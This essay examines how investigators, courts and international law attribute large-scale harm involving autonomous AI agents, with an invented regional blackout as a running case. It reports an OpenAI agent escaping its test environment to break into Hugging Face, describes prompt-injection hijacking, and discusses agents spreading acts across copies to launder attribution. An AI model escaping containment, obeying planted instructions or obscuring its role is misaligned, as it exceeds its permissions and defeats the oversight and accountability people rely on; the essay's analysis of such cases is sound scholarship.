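# Attributing responsibility for large-scale harm to autonomous AI agents

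## What has to be established after a large-scale harm

Attributing responsibility for a large-scale harm means finding out who or what caused it and who must answer for it. A large-scale harm is an attack or accident that kills many people or does damage across a city or country. Police, accident investigators, intelligence agencies and courts have long done this work for bombings, plane crashes and computer intrusions. AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as produce text, make it harder. Software that somebody started and then left running can now carry out steps that once needed a person at a keyboard, such as finding a way into a network.

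As of early December 2026, no government, court or official inquiry has publicly attributed a mass-casualty event to an AI agent acting on its own. The nearest cases come from war. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three people. Operators had directed the drone before its targeting software took over, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which drew on New York Times reporting, although the headline *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) suggests that no person was involved. On 28 February 2026, a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed at least 157 people. An AI system had reportedly recommended the site as a target, but nobody has reported that it ordered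 or carried out the attack.

### Agents and the people around them

An AI agent is a model joined to tools and run in a loop. The model, usually a large language model, receives a text describing the task and the situation so far, and outputs a next step, such as a command to run or a web page to open. Ordinary software carries out the step and adds the result to the text, then the cycle repeats. A transcript is the stored record of one such run, with its inputs, tool use, outputs and any written reasoning. PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) describes agents for general readers as systems that work on their own to handle tasks for people. That description fits the run, but the headline's "without any input from humans" is inaccurate because somebody trained the model and somebody, often a different person, started the agent.

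The developer is the company or group that trained the model. The model host is the company that runs the model on its servers and keeps logs of its use; large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are also hosts. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and sets its task. The operator may have a sponsor, a state or group that directs, pays or shelters it. A proxy is a person, company or agent that acts for another and so hides who is behind the act. An agent can be a proxy for a person. A person can also act as a proxy for an agent, as when an agent hires a courier online who never learns who or what placed the order.

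One espionage campaign involved most of these roles. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to carry out intrusions against roughly thirty targets. Anthropic was the developer and host, the group was the operator, and the Chinese state was the sponsor, if the suspicion is right.

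Each party holds a different piece of the evidence. In the usual arrangement described by Chocron and colleagues, the host records every call to the model against an account but does not see what the agent does in the world. The victim sees what the agent does but not the account. The operator controls the parts in between, including the instructions, the tools and the loop that calls the model. If the operator instead downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, and runs it on private machines, there is no host and so there are no host logs.

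People outside all of these roles can also prompt an agent to act. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) includes a case in which the request came from someone other than the agent's owner, and leaves open whether that person, the owner, or the designer was at fault. It adds that responsibility spreads further when agents trigger one another. It also notes that the people around an agent tend to treat its owner as responsible, while the agent does not reliably act as if it were accountable to that owner.

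### What happened, what caused it, who must answer

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) distinguish three questions that people often conflate when they argue about a disaster: what happened, what caused it, and who must answer for it. In *HANSARD*, a proposed design for gathering evidence on groups of AI agents, they hold that each question has its own standard of evidence.

Finding out what happened is reconstruction. Investigators establish which commands ran on which machine, at what time, and what failed next.

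Finding the cause takes more, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened but for a given act. If not, the act is a but-for cause. Most disasters have several such causes, some of them blameless. The test can also fail to identify any cause. Suppose two agents each send a command that opens a circuit breaker. Either command alone would have opened it, so neither is a but-for cause, even though the commands did open the breaker. Sardianos and colleagues warn that agents expecting an investigation could create this situation on purpose by spreading an act across interchangeable agents, a tactic they call attribution laundering.

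Who must answer for a harm depends on rules as well as facts. An employer may owe damages for a worker's mistake. Under strict liability, a company can owe money for an accident even if it took every care to prevent it. The technician who connected a faulty part on instructions may not have to answer for the accident, despite being a but-for cause of it. A court also needs the correct sequence of events to hold the right party to account, so Sardianos and colleagues go too far when they write that regulators and courts require only accountability.

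After the strike on a school in Minab, evidence of what happened emerged quickly, but the death toll remained unsettled. Munitions experts who examined images of missile fragments for NBC News and CNN found them consistent with Tomahawk cruise missiles. An analysis in Just Security noted that the United States is the only country in the conflict known to operate Tomahawks. A UN fact-finding mission later reported that a US airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles. The mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while another UN communication cited information that at least 168 people had died.

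The cause took longer, and accounts of it shifted. Critics blamed AI within days. In March Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported from former military officials and others familiar with the campaign that human analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, and concluded that the early speculation about AI was wrong. By October that conclusion looked premature. Bloomberg's reporting, which EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises, was that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI-assisted targeting software, then included it among the recommended targets, and that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Civilian-harm specialists had not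 assessed the site. The two accounts fit together well enough. An outdated label can be a but-for cause, and so can the software that passed it on and the people who did not check. (Maven recommends targets and does not strike them, so it is not an agent in the full sense.)

Some people addressed who must answer for the strike before its cause was established. An essay in Lawfare placed the problem with the Defense Department, whether or not AI was part of the targeting. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) noted in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that the Pentagon had issued no official statement four and a half months after the bombing. Its inquiry was still unpublished in late October.

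### Four explanations to tell apart

When an AI agent appears in the chain of events, an investigator has four explanations to consider.

A person may have deployed the agent to cause the harm, as they would once have used a hired hacker or a home-made tool. Chocron and colleagues mention a lone operator who combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies.

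An operator with a legitimate purpose may also have deployed an agent that did harm by accident or after a hijacking. A misconfigured agent that checks prices can send so many requests that it crashes the service it is checking. An attacker can hijack an agent through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, so that the agent follows them as though they came from its operator. The operator of a hijacked agent did not intend the harm, so tracing the agent to its operator leads investigators to an innocent or merely careless party and does not identify the attacker.

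An agent may also have acted outside anyone's instructions or control, as when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) described responsibility in such cases as legally untested. At the scale of a national emergency, such cases remain a subject for exercises, such as the one on a global cyberattack by rogue agents that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran for the research organisation RAND. Chocron and colleagues group runaway agents with accidents because in both the operator meant no harm. That grouping works for tracing an agent to an account, but attributing responsibility requires separating the two, because a misconfigured agent acts on a setting that somebody chose, while a runaway agent may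 have pursued a goal that nobody gave it. It is also hard to prove that an agent ran away, because the investigator has to rule out every hidden instruction from the operator and from anyone else who could have reached the agent.

Finally, an AI may be blamed for something it did not do, through an honest mistake, an excuse by the person at fault, or a false flag, which is evidence planted to make an act look like someone else's. An example of an honest mistake occurred on 13 November 2026, when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide for more than four hours. The agency had just introduced an AI system called SMART, and people immediately suspected it. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reported the same evening that the FAA had ruled it out. *The FAA's explanation is more terrifying than a cover-up* (Rahmanan,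 2026) describes preliminary findings that point to a flood of network traffic, which may have begun at sites in Texas and Arkansas. A contractor had been installing a router at the Arkansas site. The trouble spread to 17 of the country's 22 air traffic control centres, and the government found no evidence of a cyberattack.

Days later, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on Fox News that a technology expert had suggested "super intelligence" as a possible cause of that week's outages in aviation, banking and Microsoft services (Edwards, 2026, *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*). Mullin described a mechanism in which fast AI-written repairs set off further changes in old systems. That mechanism is not absurd, but the findings point to a router as the cause of the grounded flights.

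The explanations can also combine. If a person aims an agent at one company and it spreads to fifty others, that person intended the attack but perhaps not its scale.

### How much certainty each decision requires

An intelligence agency, a civil court and a criminal court can properly reach different conclusions from the same evidence because they require different degrees of certainty.

An intelligence judgement is advice to a government that may have to act before the facts are established. US agencies state how likely something is, where "likely" means a probability of roughly 55 to 80 percent, and how confident they are in that judgement. Their confidence is low, moderate or high, depending on the quality of the underlying sources and reasoning. An agency may therefore judge that a certain state was likely behind an attack but have only low confidence in that judgement.

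In a civil case, where one party sues another for money, the claimant usually has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, meaning a probability above 50 percent. English lawyers call this the balance of probabilities and American lawyers call it the preponderance of the evidence. A criminal court convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges mostly refuse to put a number on that, though legal writers often suggest 90 percent or more. The two standards can lead to different verdicts, as when a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of two murders in 1995 and a civil jury found him liable over the same attack in 1997. Criminal courts must usually also decide what the accused knew or intended. If an AI agent chose its own steps, that is harder to prove than the sequence of events.

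International bodies have their own standards of proof. The UN mission's wording on Minab was "reasonable grounds to believe", a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity.

### An invented case: the winter power failure

In an invented case, electricity fails across a region during a winter cold spell and 60 people die. Investigators find traces of an AI agent on the power company's network. A militant group claims responsibility. Then a message appears in which the agent supposedly says that it acted alone and on nobody's orders.

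So far, it is established only that the power failed, people died, and an agent had been on the network. It is not established that the agent's commands caused the outage, since a faulty relay or a contractor's router could have caused it on the same night. The group has claimed responsibility, but militant groups have claimed attacks they did not carry out. Anybody could have written the message. Even if the agent produced it, Sardianos and colleagues would treat it as an artefact to be explained rather than as testimony, because what a model writes about its own reasons is not reliable evidence of what drove its actions.

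All four explanations fit the evidence. The group may have deployed the agent, and the message may be a decoy or a malfunction. The agent may belong to a maintenance firm, and a bad configuration or a hijacker may have caused it to attack the grid. It may have escaped from a test and acted on no one's instructions, in which case the group is falsely claiming responsibility. Or the agent may have contributed nothing significant to the harm, and someone at the power company may be relieved that it can be blamed.

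Suppose that after some months the evidence supports a 60 percent probability that the group used the agent to cut the power, with the rest divided among the other explanations. An intelligence agency could tell its government that the group was likely responsible. Families of the dead could win a civil suit against the group if they could find someone to serve with court papers, but a prosecutor with the same evidence could not properly get a conviction.

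## The view that whoever deployed the agent is responsible

One view is that AI agents change very little about who is responsible for harm. An agent is not a legal person. It cannot own property, defend a lawsuit or serve a sentence, so the law has to treat its acts as someone else's, usually the operator's. Lawyers who hold this view accept that agents surprise the people who run them, but argue that employees and hired militias have always done so too, and that courts have rules for such cases.

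In the hypothetical winter power failure, the agent's message claiming sole responsibility would therefore not change who is responsible. The militant group would be responsible for the deaths if it ran the agent. A maintenance firm that ran the agent would also be responsible, though perhaps only for carelessness.

### Employers, principals and risky agents

The Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) note in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that many legal rules make liability depend on the mental state, or mens rea, of whoever did the harm. In the United States, for example, a person who defames a public figure is liable only if they knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Current AI systems have no intentions in the human sense, so if a court considered only the software's mental state, a company could escape liability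 simply by giving an employee's work to a machine.

Their remedy uses two devices that courts already apply to people and companies. A court can ascribe an intention to the AI by presuming that the AI intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or it can apply an objective standard, which measures conduct against what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what anyone was thinking. A driver who runs a red light while daydreaming is negligent under such a standard. With either device, the duty falls on the people who design, deploy or maintain the software.

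The comparison with employment explains why those people would be responsible for the harm. In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. An employer is the principal of its employees, so it can owe damages for their mistakes on the job. Ayres and Balkin think people who use AI should be similarly liable when it causes harm. A principal can also be liable for training or supervising an agent badly, and Ayres and Balkin extend this to anyone who negligently deploys a poorly trained program or designs a dangerous one. A company that hosts a program for others to use has a duty to make it reasonably safe if a reasonable person would know that it may cause harm.

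These rules share the principle that nobody should owe a lower duty of care after replacing a human agent with an AI. Contract law already works roughly like this. For example, a Connecticut statute allows two parties' electronic agents to form a binding contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing.

Objective standards can be harsh, and courts sometimes require proof of an actual state of mind so that people are not frightened out of lawful conduct, as the US Supreme Court did for criminal threats in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Ayres and Balkin reply that software has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened. That is true but does not fully answer the objection, because the people who would pay damages can be frightened out of useful projects. Ayres and Balkin rely on the flexibility of negligence law to limit this effect.

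Their worked examples are defamation and copyright, neither of which involves deaths. When a model invents a list of crimes that a real person supposedly committed, they would treat the model as a defectively designed product rather than as a reckless journalist. They would then examine each company that trained it, adjusted it or offered it to the public, as well as any user who published the result without checking it. Applying the same method to the power failure would mean examining the maintenance firm's settings, the host's safeguards and the developer's testing. The inquiry begins with whoever deployed the agent, but the theory spreads liability more widely, and several parties might each owe damages.

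People can hold this view and still accept that agents are more than simple tools. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) draw on experiments in which AI agents persisted in goals and formed their own strategies, and they set out factors for deciding when a court should treat such conduct as intentional. They still oppose legal personhood for AI. They argue that whether something is a person is a separate question from who is responsible for its conduct, so a court can give legal effect to what an agent did and hold a company responsible for it.

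### California's AB 316

California has put part of this view into law. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, applies to lawsuits against a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The defendant may not assert as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff."

The bill's author had smaller harms in mind than a regional blackout. The announcement by Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), cites cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. But the bill's wording isn't limited to chatbots or to any scale of injury. It defines AI as any machine-based system, at whatever level of autonomy, that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence physical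 or virtual environments. That definition easily covers an agent that sends commands to a power station.

The section removes one defence and creates no new grounds for a lawsuit. California law already made people responsible for injuries they caused by failing to use ordinary care, according to the bill analysis by the California Legislature (2025), and a plaintiff still has to prove a case under that rule or another. Defendants also keep most of their arguments. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), as introduced, did not list the surviving defences or mention people who modify an AI. The final text allows any other affirmative defence under the California Civil Code, including evidence about causation or foreseeability. It also allows evidence that other people or companies share the fault, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The law firm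 Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow but targeted.

Suppose the families of the dead sue the maintenance firm in California. Under AB 316, the firm could not escape liability by pleading that its agent acted by itself. It could still argue that a faulty relay cut the power, that an intruder hijacked the agent, or that no reasonable operator would have foreseen an attack on the grid. The last argument comes close to the barred defence, since the firm would be saying that nobody could have predicted what its agent would do. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, argues that courts should not excuse a developer merely because the exact route to the harm was new or obscure. AB 316 leaves that question to the courts, and it does not help a plaintiff who cannot find the defendant.

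### When an agent's conduct counts as a state's

A state acts only through people, so international law has long needed rules on whose conduct counts as the state's own. The main ones are in the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as binding customary law. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) counts 154 instances between 1973 and January 2010 in which international courts, tribunals and similar bodies referred to the articles, their drafts or their commentaries. Australia and Brazil both hold that the ordinary rules cover cyber operations, according to statements collected by CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence centre.

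Legal attribution is narrower than attribution in intelligence work. In GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), a group of Chinese and European experts separates it from technical and political attribution. Only legal attribution can establish that a state committed a wrongful act. A state is responsible when conduct is legally its own and breaks one of its obligations. The state need not have intended the breach, unless the obligation makes intent an element. This fits the view that agents change little, because in most cases nobody has to find intent in the software.

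Samuli Haataja, a law lecturer at Griffith University, worked through the rules in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021). He calls software autonomous if it can pursue goals people give it without continual outside instructions. States have had such software for some time. Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, reportedly damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The target computers were not connected to a network, so it had to work without contact with its makers. Mayhem, which won a 2016 US government contest between automated hacking systems, chose on its own which flaws to patch and which opponents to attack, and its choices often surprised its developers.

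### An agent run by a state organ

The simplest case is an agent run by an army or intelligence service. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is the conduct of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank. A group without official status also counts as an organ if it depends completely on the state and merely serves as its instrument. If a military unit sends an agent into a foreign power grid, the state is responsible for the consequences. Haataja finds it irrelevant that the agent chose its own way in, since officials acquired, programmed or launched it, and their conduct is the state's.

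Haataja also considers whether a state could avoid responsibility by giving software agents legal personality in its domestic law and then blaming them. A committee of the European Parliament had suggested in 2016 that lawmakers study a status of "electronic person" for advanced robots. Haataja thinks a state could not avoid responsibility this way, because attribution under international law depends on the real relationship between the state and whatever acts for it. An agent that officials build and run would be an organ of the state or something very close to one.

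### An agent run by a hired group

Article 5 covers private bodies to which a state's law gives some governmental authority. Suppose a state authorises a company to protect government networks by passive means, and the company's agent hacks back at an intruder without permission. Haataja follows an example in the Tallinn Manual, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, and concludes that the state is responsible because hacking back was incidental to the company's official job. The state would not be responsible if the company added ransomware to the agent to make money for itself.

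Most hired hackers have no legal mandate, so the relevant rule is Article 8, under which a state is responsible for people who act "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of," that state. Any one of the three is enough, and the legal scholar Mačák argues that each is a separate standard. Most litigation has been about control.

In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered whether the United States was responsible for abuses by the contras, rebels it had financed, trained and equipped in their war against Nicaragua's government. The United States had also helped to select targets. The court held it responsible for its own support, but not for the contras' abuses in general, since the contras could have committed those without American control. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the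 abuses took place.

The appeals chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia thought this too strict. In 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, it required only "overall control" of an organised armed force. A state has overall control when it helps plan and supervise the force's military operations as well as funding and equipping it. The commission's commentary plays down the conflict between the two courts, because the tribunal was trying an individual and had to decide whether the war was international, not whether Yugoslavia owed compensation.

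In its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice kept to the effective control test. It required a state's instructions to concern each operation in which violations occurred, so general encouragement of a group's activities was not enough. It also held that the rules of attribution do not vary with the nature of the wrongful act, as Lexology notes in a discussion of investment disputes, so the same test applied to genocide. The court did not attribute the Srebrenica massacre to Serbia, but it found that Serbia had failed in a separate duty to prevent it.

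The choice between the tests could decide whether a state is responsible for what a hired group does with an agent. Suppose a state pays the militant group in the power failure, supplies the agent and helps to plan a campaign of sabotage, but lets the group choose each target. The state might have overall control of the group, but it would not have effective control of the attack on that grid. Under the effective control test, the attack would not count as the state's own act, although supplying the agent might break another rule. If an official had told the group to cut that region's power, the state would be responsible for the attack.

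The Tallinn Manual similarly holds that a state that merely gives a group ordinary malware does not have effective control over what the group later does with it. So calling hackers "state-sponsored", as investigators did with the group that used Claude Code for espionage, does not by itself show that the sponsor is legally responsible.

A state can also become responsible for conduct afterwards, under Article 11, if it acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own, as Iran's leaders did after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. Haataja cites an analysis by Nicholas Tsagourias and Michael Farrell, which concluded that American officials' remarks to the press about Stuxnet would not have met this standard because adoption must be explicit and come from the highest levels of government. A government would not become responsible for the blackout by welcoming it, but it might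 if it used its own cyber forces to shield the agent so that the attack could continue.

### An agent that exceeds its instructions

If the operator is a state organ, Article 7 makes the state responsible even when the organ exceeds its authority or ignores orders, so long as the organ was acting in an official capacity. In the leading case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman in Mexico, took him to a barracks and eventually shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible in 1929, even assuming the officers' superiors had forbidden their actions, because the officers had used their official status and the means that came with it. By contrast, a tribunal did not hold Iran responsible when an Iran Air employee demanded extra money from a passenger before letting the passenger's daughter board, because the employee was acting privately.

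For Haataja, what matters is whether the official who used the agent was acting in an official capacity. If a military agent spreads from a power station to a hospital that nobody meant to attack, the state is responsible for the harm to both. If an officer secretly redirects the agent against a competitor of the officer's family business, the state may have a defence. That defence would be hard to establish, because software doesn't show whether its user is acting officially, and an attack through a known government server looks official.

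A state can more easily avoid responsibility for the acts of a group it hires. The commission's commentary to Article 8 distinguishes conduct incidental to the mission from conduct that clearly went beyond it. A state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally assume the risk that they will carry out those instructions unlawfully. But if the state had effective control of the operation, it is responsible even when the group ignored particular instructions.

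Haataja imagines a state that hires a group to sabotage one uranium enrichment plant. The group's agent also disrupts a plant in a third country. He would attribute both attacks to the state, because the second resulted from poor programming done for the mission. He would not attribute an attack to the state if the group had programmed the agent to carry it out for the group's own purposes.

### The duty over territory

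A state may be responsible for an attack even when the attack was not its own act. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships that had struck mines in Albanian waters. The court did not need to find that Albania laid the mines, because Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. Lawyers use the term due diligence for a state's general duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm other states.

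This duty could matter a good deal for agents. If the agent in the power failure ran on servers in a country whose government knew of the attack and could have stopped it, that government might be responsible for failing to act, though not for the attack itself. That could be true even if no one ever established who had launched the agent.

Chatham House (2026) lists due diligence among the rules relevant to cyber proxies, but warns that international law has important limits as a means of constraining or punishing them. It is often hard to prove that a government knew about the harmful activity, and an agent may move between data centres in several countries before any of their governments learns of it. Some governments, including Israel's, doubt that the duty of due diligence binds states in cyberspace.

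### Can control tests written for people fit an agent?

The main objection to extending these rules is that judges wrote the control tests for people. The contras had commanders who could understand an order, refuse it or stop when told to. An agent may turn a one-sentence instruction into thousands of steps that nobody planned, faster than anyone could review them. Its sponsor could then truthfully deny having directed the operation that did the damage. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) treats the assessment of responsibility for partly autonomous systems as an open question, and raises the concern that faster AI-assisted targeting leaves less time for human legal review.

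Haataja replies that people control software before it runs. A programmer builds orders into the software, whereas a commander controls fighters by continuing to give orders. An agent may spend months inside a closed network and take steps its makers did not foresee, but it is still pursuing the goal they gave it with the abilities they gave it. His later paper, *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law* (2024), concedes that AI makes unintended effects more likely and adds legal complexity, but finds that the core legal issues are the same as in other cyber operations.

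That reply works for Stuxnet but less well for agents built on language models. Haataja's 2021 argument assumed that software cannot act contrary to its instructions, which is true if the instructions are its code. A present-day agent's behaviour comes largely from training by a developer who may have no connection to the state, and the operator adds instructions in ordinary language that the model may not follow. For example, nobody had instructed the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face to do so.

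Most of his conclusion holds without the premise. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for soldiers who disobey orders, and it would be odd if it were not also responsible for a disobedient agent used by the same army, especially as launching the agent was a human act. The case of the hired group is harder, because someone would have to decide whether the agent's own choices were incidental to the mission or clearly beyond it, and there may be no order or private motive to examine. Obligations that require intent are harder still. A state commits genocide only if it intends to destroy a group, so it could be responsible for everything its agent did and still not have committed genocide. This is one form of what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

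Shruti Rajagopalan raises a more practical difficulty in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). The law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, from the Roman *universitas*, a kind of corporate body, to companies, Hindu idols and rivers. Each acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question, punish and replace. AI agents act without legal status, and sometimes without any identifiable person who fills that role. Rajagopalan argues for concentrating on enforcement rather than making AI agents legal persons.

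A defender of the view can answer that somebody started the agent, even if nobody knows who. But an unknown operator cannot be sued. The tribunal in the Iran Air case also required reasonable certainty about who had acted and how they were connected to the state before it would hold the state responsible.

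## The view that autonomy can leave no person at fault

Investigators may identify the operator and still have nobody they can fairly blame. Some philosophers argue that a machine can cause a death for which no person is at fault, because nobody controlled or could have predicted what it did. They call this a responsibility gap. The gap would remain even if investigators knew every fact about the event, unlike the uncertainty in an unsolved crime.

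The word "responsible" has several meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between causing an event, having duties that come with a role, being liable to a legal sanction, and being morally responsible. A storm, for example, can be responsible for a blackout only in the causal sense. The gap argument is mainly about moral fault and the criminal penalties that usually depend on it.

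### How makers and operators lose control

The argument dates from 2004. *The responsibility gap*, by Matthias, starts from the principle that a person is responsible for an act only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who had control. The manufacturer specifies what the device will do, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for the results. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is at fault, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes.

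Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records what each stretch of ground looks like and how hard it was to cross, then uses those records to choose its route. The rover drives into a hole, though the operator gave no command to go there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias argues that neither had enough control over the decision to be justly blamed, so nobody is responsible.

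Matthias thinks programmers have gradually been losing control. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect and explain all of it, but a neural network's knowledge is spread over numerical weights that nobody can read directly. A system that learns by trial and error while in use must make mistakes to improve, and a mobile agent may make them where its maker cannot see. Human supervision cannot always solve these problems, because some machines are faster or better informed than the person watching them. Matthias also doubts that society will give up such machines.

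Much of this fits present-day AI agents, but the part about learning fits less well. The models behind most agents do not change while in use, although the agents collect notes and other text that affect their next steps. A developer can therefore test the same model that customers will run, so "nobody could have known" is a weaker excuse than it was for the rover.

### A war crime without a culprit

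Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied the argument to war. In his example, an aircraft controlled by an AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft makes no targeting error and acts for reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who acted for the same reasons would face trial.

Sparrow first considers the programmers, who are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong people, and a system that learns can make choices they did not predict or encourage. Blaming them in that case would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

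Sparrow accepts that a commanding officer can be held responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, just as an officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, he thinks the officer's orders no longer determine what it does, and at some point it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible.

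The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argued that someone can be held responsible only if they can be punished, and can be punished only if they can suffer. People would also have to take the machine's suffering seriously enough to feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. He saw no prospect of such a machine in the foreseeable future.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders do not fully control them but are too young to be responsible for what they do. The comparison partly weakens his argument, because recruiting children under 15 to fight is itself a war crime, so the commander has committed a serious wrong before any child kills anyone. Sparrow could answer that the commander is guilty of the recruitment but that no one is responsible for the particular killings.

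Sparrow nevertheless argues that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires somebody to answer for each death and these weapons make that impossible.

### The wish to punish someone

Civil law can fill much of the gap by making someone pay without proof of fault. Danaher argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that the gap in punishment is harder to fill. People who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer. In experiments, people punish rule-breakers even at a cost to themselves, and they base penalties more on what the offender deserves than on what would deter others. As robots do more, they will cause more of the harm. But robots lack the mental capacities that blame requires, and their makers may have neither intended the harm nor been reckless about it. In those cases, people will want to punish someone even though nobody deserves it.

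A strict believer in deserved punishment could say that nothing has gone wrong, since no guilty person has escaped. Danaher accepts this but worries about the effects of an unsatisfied wish to punish someone. The public may turn on a scapegoat, lose trust in the courts or punish people without them. The demands to punish individual bankers after the 2008 financial crisis suggest that fining a company may not satisfy that wish.

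A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, illustrates the first danger, that blame can easily settle on the person nearest the machine. Uber's self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors declined to charge the company and charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking away from the road and bore some blame, but Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during self-driving tests. The pressure to blame someone would be far greater after a winter power failure that killed 60 people.

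One proposal is to treat senior managers like military commanders, who can be guilty of crimes their troops commit. Danaher cites General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed in 1946 for atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines, although his communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know what the troops were doing. A rule that strict can punish people who do not deserve it, while a more lenient one may again leave no one at fault. Either rule would be hard to apply to a loose network of developers with no hierarchy.

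Danaher has since become less troubled by some responsibility gaps. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that they are sometimes welcome, because delegating a painful choice to a machine can spare people a heavy burden. That might apply to deciding which patient gets a scarce treatment, but it gives little reason to welcome a gap after an attack.

### Replies from those who deny the gap

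The simplest reply is that a person can be at fault for starting a machine they don't understand. The maintenance firm in the power failure might not have foreseen which breaker its agent would open, but if it gave the agent live control of the grid without knowing how the agent would behave, it took an obvious risk with other people's lives. Danaher thinks it would be unfair to call the creation of every autonomous machine reckless, since society does not treat other useful devices that way. That is true of a robot vacuum cleaner, but recklessness depends on what could go wrong, and a grid failure in winter can kill many people.

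There is also no gap when the operator wanted the harm. If a militant group tells an agent to black out a region and lets it work out how, the group intended the resulting deaths or at least accepted them. The argument therefore applies mostly to accidents and runaway agents, and only when everyone took proper care. Danaher (2017) recognises in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* that much also depends on how autonomous the machine really is.

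Kiener offers a more ambitious reply in *AI and Responsibility*, arguing that AI produces an abundance of responsibility. Kiener means answerability, the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to those it harmed. On this account, a person is answerable if they caused a harm and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. The model case is a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened, even if he can only say that he did his best.

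When an autonomous vehicle kills someone, the engineers, testers, regulators and users who contributed to the crash may all owe an account of their part in it. The involvement of others does not excuse any of them, though those who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer.

Kiener's view would give the families of the dead a moral claim to explanations from the maintenance firm, the developer and others who helped cause the power failure. It would not give them anyone to blame, because people who took due care can explain themselves fully without being at fault. It also relies on knowing who caused the harm. So Kiener shows that people can still have obligations when no one is at fault, but does not close Danaher's retribution gap.

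Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that moral responsibility is flexible enough to extend to the technology itself. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, distinguishes such sceptics from those who accept that gaps exist but see little reason for concern. For mass-casualty events, a narrower position seems best supported: gaps can occur, but an operator who gives a poorly understood agent the means to kill many people is usually at fault for doing so.

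### When no single agent made the difference

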